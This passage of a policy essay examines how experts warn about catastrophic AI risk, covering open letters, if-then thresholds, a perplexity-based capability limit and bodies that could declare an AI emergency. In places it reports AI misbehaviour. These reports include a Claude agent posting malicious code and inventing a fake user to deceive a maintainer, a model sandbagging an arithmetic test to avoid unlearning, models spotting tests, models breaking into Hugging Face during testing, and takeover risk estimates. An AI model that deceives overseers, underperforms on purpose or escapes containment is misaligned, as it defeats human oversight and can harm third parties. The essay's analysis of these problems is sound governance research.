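A specific demand also gives people more to disagree with. Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought six months was far too short. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, contacted early signatories and found that many had not expected a pause to happen, and that relatively few feared AI would soon threaten humanity's existence. People who sign the same letter may therefore hold different views of the danger.

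Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organizers said they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can respectably voice.

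Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, though Meta's leaders did not. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers verified signatories by email or personal contact. The pause letter had at first carried forged signatures, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, and a list that readers can't trust does little to make voicing concern socially safer. The three chief executives could sign partly because the 22-word statement committed them to so little that they could agree with all of it and still start larger training runs.

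In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published a short text with a firm demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that such AI would be safe and controllable. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign this one.

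Even so, signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Stuart Russell saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text they signed doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or which current training runs, if any, would have to stop. Eleven months later, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still urging governments to act.

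Unlike an open letter, the International AI Safety Report has no signatories backing a demand. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. This helps governments that disagree about policy to work from the same facts, and officials can cite the report without seeming to have joined a campaign. Governments may still decline to back it, as the United States did with the second edition after backing the first, according to TIME. The field also moves too fast for an annual report, and PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that shorter updates were added for this reason.

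Bengio, who chairs the report, goes much further when he speaks for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions, and he called for immediate action. A UN scientific panel he co-chairs warned in July that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If the panel is right, an alarm needs more than a report that summarizes evidence.

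### Who feels freer to speak

A warning probably has the most influence on people who resemble the person giving it. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, admitted that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming that networks smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that we don't know how to keep it under control, as Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’*. An older researcher who has also had second thoughts can follow Hinton without seeming to have joined a fringe cause.

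Paul Christiano began his lectures with what he called the most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel a week later, he called for a halt to work on better training algorithms until companies are secure enough to prevent theft of the results. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Still, OpenAI employees who agree with him can now point out that a board member shares their view.

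Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He also thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. A letter signed by staff at both companies could show each of them that the others agreed.

On November 16, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay by 青原 (2026) titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and unilateral export controls.

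The China analyst Matt Sheehan called the party journal essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that some may read it as the journal's own view and that it contains no call to slow down. The essay therefore has almost no authority, but it may be valuable as permission to discuss extinction risk, because Chinese officials can now quote a party journal instead of an American company. American warnings had already reached China by then, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that those from Anthropic's researchers were drawing attention there.

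The superintelligence statement had the widest reach in the United States. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and evangelical leaders. Voters in either party could find someone from their own side on the list, which may make worry about AI less likely to become partisan.

### Do people change their minds?

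In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov and colleagues ran an experiment with 10,527 people. Those who learned that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change estimated the consensus more accurately afterwards, and were slightly more convinced and more worried, but they were no more supportive of public action. Also telling some participants that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis had no additional effect.

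Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues had more success publicising doctors' consensus on vaccines in the Czech Republic (*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). About 90% of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, but the public's most common guess was 50%. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the effect lasted throughout the nine-month study. People could act on this message by making an appointment, but no one can pause AI on their own.

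AI experts have no consensus comparable to the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet. The nearest equivalent in Grace's surveys is that 58% of researchers saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That result is harder to remember, and someone could reasonably find it reassuring.

Experts may also worry that they will lose credibility if they make a specific demand. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist. The scientist lost no credibility by recommending limits on carbon emissions from power plants, but lost some by recommending more nuclear power plants. Taking sides in an election seems riskier. When Floyd Zhang (2023) showed Trump supporters that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden, they trusted the journal less and requested its COVID-19 articles 38% less often. On this evidence,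 asking for a pause need not damage AI researchers' credibility unless the public comes to see a pause as one party's policy.

There is less research on the AI letters themselves. Igor Ryazanov and colleagues (2024) studied 5,846 news articles from the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. After the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists increasingly associated AI with danger. The pause letter appeared in the middle of that rise and may have contributed to it, but ChatGPT was surely the main cause.

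An effect on public opinion is also hard to find. A poll shortly before the extinction statement had already found that 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. The superintelligence statement came with a poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports a later poll in which 69% supported a prohibition, but differences in wording could easily explain the five-point rise. Campaigners also tend to overstate such results. In the poll released with the superintelligence statement, only 5% supported unregulated development, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Some of that 95% may have had no opinion.

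Politicians responded to the letters of 2023. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act endorsed the pause letter's core message, though not its more alarmist statements, and asked for a global summit. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced one in June, just over a week after the extinction statement. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address. The summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

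The extinction statement was probably less powerful than its timing suggests. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before it appeared, so he might have called a summit anyway. The statement did give him and von der Leyen something to quote, and a head of government would have found it much harder to bring up human extinction on their own judgment. None of this led to the pause the first letter had demanded.

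### Reasons for distrust

The companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement stood to gain from it. The warning made their products sound powerful, and expensive rules might keep smaller rivals out. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source models. But in June TIME had reported that OpenAI privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. This is evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted strict rules, though it also suggests that the company's public warnings committed it to little.

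Commercial interest can't explain why so many people outside the companies signed. Many signatories were professors, and Hinton left Google that same spring so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on his employer. Commercial interest also doesn't explain everything that insiders say. Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes both companies look bad.

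It seems sensible to give a warning more weight when it comes with a request that would hurt the person making it. By that standard Altman's signature in 2023 is worth very little, and his absence from the 2025 list is a better guide to what he was then willing to give up. (The limits on AI's capabilities that he and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would cost OpenAI more, if anybody enforced them.)

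Critics also complain that these statements use famous names in place of an argument. The 2023 statement, at 22 words, has no room for one, and readers have no reason to think that Prince Harry, who signed the 2025 statement, knows how AI models behave. His signature is close to worthless as evidence, though it may help people who have never heard of Bengio bring up the subject. Even Hinton's expertise is in building neural networks, which doesn't make him good at predicting how they will affect the world.

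Christiano at least gave his audience a specific case to examine, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

Listeners can also check Christiano's estimates against each other. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. At 10% a year, the risk over three years would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³). A 50% risk over three years requires an average of about 21% a year. The two estimates are compatible because Christiano thinks that much of the risk comes later and would be significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions.

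Repetition may be a harder problem. If someone gives the same warning every year, listeners learn less from it each time, because they could have predicted it. They learn more when the warning changes. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover, at any date, at 22%. His newer estimates are much more alarming, and he could say what changed his mind, including METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Collective statements are harder to update in this way, since organizers can't revise a text after thousands of people have signed it.

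People who disagree don't appear on a list of signatories, so a long list can make a disputed view look settled. The first footnote of the pause letter cites a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues as evidence of AI's profound risks. Within days they publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing to people. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the letter because he thought the danger was exaggerated.

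In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers part of Bender and Gebru's complaint, though legislators may have less attention to spare than survey participants.

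A list of the people who signed an open letter does not show why other experts' names are missing. Organizers could publish how many experts they invited, how many refused and what reasons they gave. Readers would then know how many experts were asked, as they would with a survey, but a campaign that expected many refusals would have little reason to publish that number.

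## Can a threshold agreed in advance force action?

A researcher who signs an open letter has to say publicly that she is worried now. To support a threshold, she only has to agree on what people should do if some measurement reaches a certain level, and she can agree to that even if she thinks it never will.

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges adopted a rule that halts trading when prices fall past a set threshold. The current version stops all trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Traders did not have to decide for themselves whether prices had fallen far enough to stop, or defend that decision to their bosses.

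Grace separates two questions for people who smell smoke: how likely a fire is, and how likely it would have to be before leaving made sense. Grace suspects that others are especially likely to judge them on their answer to the second. An alarm with an agreed meaning settles that question for everyone, and people can even leave while complaining that there is no fire. The head of an AI company could likewise stop a training run, as an agreed rule required, while telling investors that the rule was much too strict.

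Agreeing in advance also settles how to respond to a signal, even if people still disagree about what it means. When AI saturated the hardest mathematics benchmarks in 2026, nobody had agreed on what should follow, so people argued about what the scores meant. With a rule in place, two people who disagree about whether a test result shows real danger can still both do what they promised.

### The six parts of a trigger

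Before a threshold can make anybody act, people have to agree on what to measure, what level counts, who measures it, how others learn the result, what action must follow and what happens to anyone who ignores the rule. The table shows these parts for one danger, an AI that can break into well-defended computer systems. The middle column is an imaginary agreement between Alder and Birch, the rival companies from earlier. The right-hand column is the rule OpenAI applied to its Astra model, as set out in its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

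| Part | Agreement between Alder and Birch | OpenAI's rule for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | How many of 50 well-defended test networks a model breaks into without help | Ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step |
| Threshold | 10 of the 50 | "Critical": it can do this across many well-protected systems |
| Measurer | A government institute with access to both companies' unreleased models | OpenAI |
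| Announcement | The institute publishes the result within two days | OpenAI published its decision |
| Required act | Both companies stop training more capable models until the institute confirms that agreed safeguards work | OpenAI strengthens its safeguards |
| Penalty | A fine of a tenth of annual revenue | None that OpenAI set for itself. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework |

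A measure and a threshold alone provide only evidence. When someone independent takes the measurement and the result is announced promptly, it becomes a public signal, so Alder knows what Birch has learned. The required act and the penalty give that signal authority.

### Canaries, promises and red lines

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone worked on the first two parts in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Miners used to carry canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it overcame people, and Cremer and Whittlestone wanted similar early signs for AI. They suggested asking experts which advances depend on which others, then drawing a map with an arrow from each advance to those that depend on it. An advance with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, because several others may follow soon after AI achieves it.

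A canary of this kind is only as good as the experts' map, and experts have often been wrong about the order in which AI would learn things. It also comes with no required response. A miner who saw the bird fall already knew he had to get out, but Cremer and Whittlestone largely left governments and the public to work out what to do.

Holden Karnofsky focused on how to respond to danger in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated threshold is crossed. In Karnofsky's main example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get that help. A skeptic who thinks no model will manage this for thirty years can expect to lose little by making the promise, which also gives someone who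 expects such a model next year the protection she wants.

Karnofsky hoped that voluntary promises would prepare the way for regulation. Sixteen companies had already made such a promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to choose and publish the levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, announced at the United Nations in September 2025, was an attempt to take that choice away from companies. A red line forbids something outright, such as letting an AI control nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission. The more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They offered examples but left governments to choose the lines. President Trump's opposition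 to robust regulation makes an agreement that includes the United States unlikely.

### What companies did when they got there

In May 2025, Anthropic's testers could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, that doubt was enough to require the safeguards tied to this threshold, though Anthropic had not established that the model had reached it. The company added filters to block questions about such weapons and tightened its security against theft of the model. But about a week earlier it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders.

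In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

The threshold did have consequences. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified what safeguards such a model needed, and in August it paused some training. Its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The July hack had also pushed OpenAI in this direction, so the threshold was not the only cause.

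OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so it decided what a Critical model required when it already knew that it probably had one. It then judged for itself that Astra met those requirements. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

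OpenAI's decision may have been right, but a rival or regulator had to take its word on whether the alarm had gone off and whether the response was adequate.

Anthropic has made the biggest retreat so far. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Alder reasoned the same way about Birch. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and three further versions took effect between April 29 and July 8.

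Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people who wrote rules in 2023 couldn't have foreseen the models of 2026. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so readers can at least see what it has given up. It also keeps an archive of safety goals that it has completed or "meaningfully modified". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early.

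On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay could go on longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Because this precaution has no threshold, outsiders can't tell what would satisfy Anthropic. They therefore can't predict what it will do in January or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

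### A limit measured in perplexity

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

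Their suggested yardstick is perplexity. As a language model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Suppose it gives the two words that actually follow probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The geometric mean of those is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely words. A lower figure is better, so a limit would be a floor that no company's next model could go below. (Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.)

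Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had published the company's own scores and made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on vast amounts of text. If so, perplexity directly measures progress in that underlying intelligence. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

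The proposal includes a measure and outlines a required action. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, read OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first draft, but the principles would not have prevented anything so far.

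Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections.

The first is that perplexity doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit set between them would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

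Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. An alarm tied to perplexity would therefore have registered little change while models learned to reason. It would have registered much more change recently, because the graph shows a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

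Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its score look worse while giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on early training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

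Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses later training and proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would also track the general ability of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure precisely. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, for instance, ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. If companies had agreed to stop at double speed, they could still disagree about whether they had reached it.

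Perplexity has the opposite problem, since it can be measured precisely but nobody knows which value is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A low score is therefore a poor warning sign, but it might still work as an agreed limit, just as drivers accept a speed limit of 50 without proof that 51 is deadly.

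### Ways to miss a crossing

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the simplest way to cheat on perplexity. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and no floor on perplexity would stop it.

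Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could try something subtler. It could train the model with a perplexity of 4 to treat one ordinary word in every hundred as nearly impossible, with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ instead of 1/4. This would raise the model's loss by about 0.45 and its perplexity to more than 6. The model would be practically as useful as before, and the company could probably undo the change with a short extra round of training.

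Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read a company's training code and data, and to retrain models briefly to bring out any ability the company has hidden. It may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating, since it could have honest reasons to change how it splits text into pieces or what it trains a model to predict. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because they think a reasonable outside body could rule on disputes about the limit, people would notice the worst abuses, and companies could improve a shared standard once they had one.

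A measure can also fail without anybody gaming it. California's lawmakers chose computing power as a stand-in for ability, and developers then learned to build more capable models with less of it. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than the 10²⁶ computing operations that define a frontier model in the state. If California counts operations the same way, an incident involving one of those models might fall outside its reporting law, however capable the model was.

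A model may interfere with the results of most tests of its dangerous abilities. In 2024 the testing company Apollo Research gave several models a goal that required mathematics, then let them read that any model scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would have its knowledge of the subject removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had a reason to do well, and 34% when it had read about the threshold. That model is now old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use.

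Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers can similarly watch what models do in daily work as well as in tests. Perplexity may have an advantage because testers can measure it before a model has had the later training that would make it likely to hide anything.

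Models also keep improving between tests. Suppose a company tests every six months, and a model's score on some dangerous ability doubles every four months. A model just under the threshold at one test would be at about 2.8 times the threshold (2^1.5) by the next. To be sure of catching it in time, the company would have to sound the alarm at about 35% of the threshold, which would cause more false alarms. Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels for this reason, and in 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the one for hacking but not the critical level.

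Testing more often solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so the test itself caused the harm. A sensible rule would require better containment before testers check whether a model exceeds the threshold.

People may also rush to act before a limit applies. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market on its first day and again on its fourth, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. An AI company that expects to reach a limit in a few months has a similar reason to train as much as it can before then.

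Companies could also keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If somebody later broke or relaxed the limit, they could catch up very quickly, and anyone who stole the methods could use them straight away. Larsen and colleagues consider this flaw serious but not fatal, since the delay would still give people more time, and nearly every way of slowing AI down has the same drawback.

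### Rivals who have promised nothing

Alder and Birch each gain 1 if both pause, and a company that pauses alone loses 3. If *g*, the gain from carrying on while the other pauses, is more than 1, no alarm can help them, but a penalty can. Suppose an enforcer imposes a fine of *F* on any company that carries on past the threshold. Alder should then pause if its confidence that Birch will pause is at least (3 − *F*)/(4 − *g*).

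With *g* at 2 and no fine, the required confidence is 150%, which is impossible. A fine of 1.5 lowers it to 75%. With a fine of 3, Alder should pause regardless of what it expects Birch to do. California's maximum fine is surely trivial compared with what a leading AI company could win from a rival that had paused.

Companies have responded to the lack of a shared penalty by writing exceptions into their safety commitments. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and to announce the decision publicly. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company adopts one, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest.

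Altman and Brockman say that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that OpenAI's pause in September, after another model escaped, came "at a real competitive cost". But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price jumped when the company announced its six-week delay. Releasing a finished model late, though, sets a company back much less than not training one, and investors may have been reacting partly to the suggestion that Anthropic had something powerful to release.

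The leading American developers could agree on more through the White House Accord, under which, according to Altman, they promised to set safety standards for their systems. He sees perplexity as a candidate. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports. Neither plan would bind developers in other countries or anyone who trains a strong model from freely available parts.

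### Who can waive the rule?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to stop it at signs of trouble. The requirement to stop distinguishes a fire alarm from a company's private rule. If a company can decide after seeing a result that its rule no longer applies, competitors learn little about what it will do, and its own engineers can't count on the rule either.

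California's SB 53 makes company frameworks slightly more like alarms. Ziosi describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims about them. Under the law, a large developer must publish its framework and can be fined for not following it. But the developer may change the framework, including by withdrawing a commitment, without being fined if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

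Outside enforcement can fail when the enforcers are also the ones breaking the rule. Countries that use the euro agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, with fines for repeat offenders. This was a nearly complete trigger, but when France and Germany exceeded the limit for several years, Europe's finance ministers, including theirs, voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure. A year later, Greece admitted that it had been understating its deficits since before it joined. If a board of AI companies policed its own perplexity limit, its members could likewise suspend enforcement against themselves or misreport their results.

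A company that wanted others to rely on its promises could start by committing to give six months' public notice before weakening its framework, and to apply the old rules to every model already in training. Had OpenAI done this, it would have had to handle Astra under rules it wrote before it knew what Astra could do.

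## Which institutions could declare an AI emergency?

AI companies can rewrite their own thresholds, which is a reason to let a public body decide when a danger has become an emergency. Governments already make that decision for epidemics and volcanoes.

The World Health Organization (WHO) gets its power to declare emergencies from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that nearly every country has joined. A government that finds an unusual outbreak has to answer four questions, including whether it is serious and whether it is likely to spread abroad. If any two answers are yes, the government must tell the WHO within 24 hours. The director-general then asks a committee of outside experts whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk and may need a coordinated response.

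The committee only gives advice. In July 2022 nine of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. Governments can in turn ignore the recommendations that come with each declaration, and the WHO can't punish them for it.

### Two announcements in 2020

The committee first discussed the new coronavirus on January 22 and 23, 2020, and could not agree. Tedros declared an emergency on January 30, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China. Most countries therefore received the highest alert in international health law while they had few or no cases.

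Most governments waited, and an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, later called February 2020 a lost month. Some governments acted, though not always as the WHO wanted. The day after Tedros advised against restricting travel, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China.

On March 11 Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning in the treaty, and he said it didn't change what countries should do. That evening President Trump announced a ban on travel from most of Europe, and two days later he declared a national emergency. Within a week Spain and France had ordered people to stay at home.

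Most of these governments would probably have acted in March whatever Tedros said, because cases outside China had risen thirteenfold in the two weeks before March 11 and Italy had already locked down. The word "pandemic" may still have helped a little, because most people knew what it meant, while hardly anyone outside public health had heard of the legal term, an "emergency of international concern". The treaty's members have since added a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025.

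### Levels that are instructions

Japan's weather agency sets an alert level from 1 to 5 for many of the country's volcanoes, and most of the levels are named after what people should do. Level 2 means "do not approach the crater", level 3 "do not approach the volcano" and level 5 "evacuate". Scientists and local officials work out in advance which paths to close and which districts to empty at each level, so when the agency raises the level, a mayor only has to give the order.

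The United States Geological Survey uses four volcano alert levels, from Normal to Warning, that describe only the volcano's activity. Local officials choose the response. This makes sense in a country where one eruption may threaten a town and another may threaten only an uninhabited island in Alaska, but it leaves officials with more to decide during the crisis.

A prescribed action doesn't help if the alert level is wrong. In September 2014, Mount Ontake was at level 1, which the Japan Meteorological Agency then labeled "normal", although the agency's instruments had recorded a burst of small earthquakes about two weeks before. The volcano erupted around noon on a Saturday, when hikers were crowded near the summit, and 63 people died or were never found. The agency later replaced "normal" with a reminder that the volcano is active. Any alert scale for AI would carry the same risk that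 people take its lowest level as an assurance of safety.

### Five tests

Five things seem to give a declaration its force. The body making it needs a legal mandate, independence from those who would rather it kept quiet, and access to the data. People need to already know what the declaration means, and it should prescribe an action.

The WHO has a strong mandate, but in January 2020 it depended on China for most of its data, few people understood its emergency declaration, and each government chose its own response. Japan's volcano warnings do better on the last two points. The table applies the same tests to the bodies that might raise an alarm about AI.

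| Body | Legal mandate | Independence | Access to data | Known meaning | Prescribed act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | AI Act | Members must be independent of AI developers | The Commission can demand it | Defined in law but little known | None, though the Commission may act |
| US government testers | Executive order | Part of the government | Voluntary | Secret threshold | None |
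| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | Part of a ministry | Voluntary | None | None |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Members serve as individuals | No power to demand it | An annual report | None |
| US Super Intelligence Force | The president's decision | Led by senior officials | Reporting system planned | None so far | None so far |

The EU's panel has the closest thing to an alarm. Under the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert", with reasons, to the European Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use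 these powers since August 2026.

But every step after the alert is optional. The Act doesn't require the Commission to investigate, or the panel to tell the public that it has sent an alert. Nobody seems to have reported an alert so far, which is weak evidence that the panel hasn't sent one. The power to withdraw a model from the market is also poorly suited to a model that its developer is still testing, as OpenAI was when it lost control of its models in July.

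In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The section of the order that covers these models does not authorize compulsory licensing.

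Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, although the agency can hardly test an unreleased model that a company doesn't share. The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than it looks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

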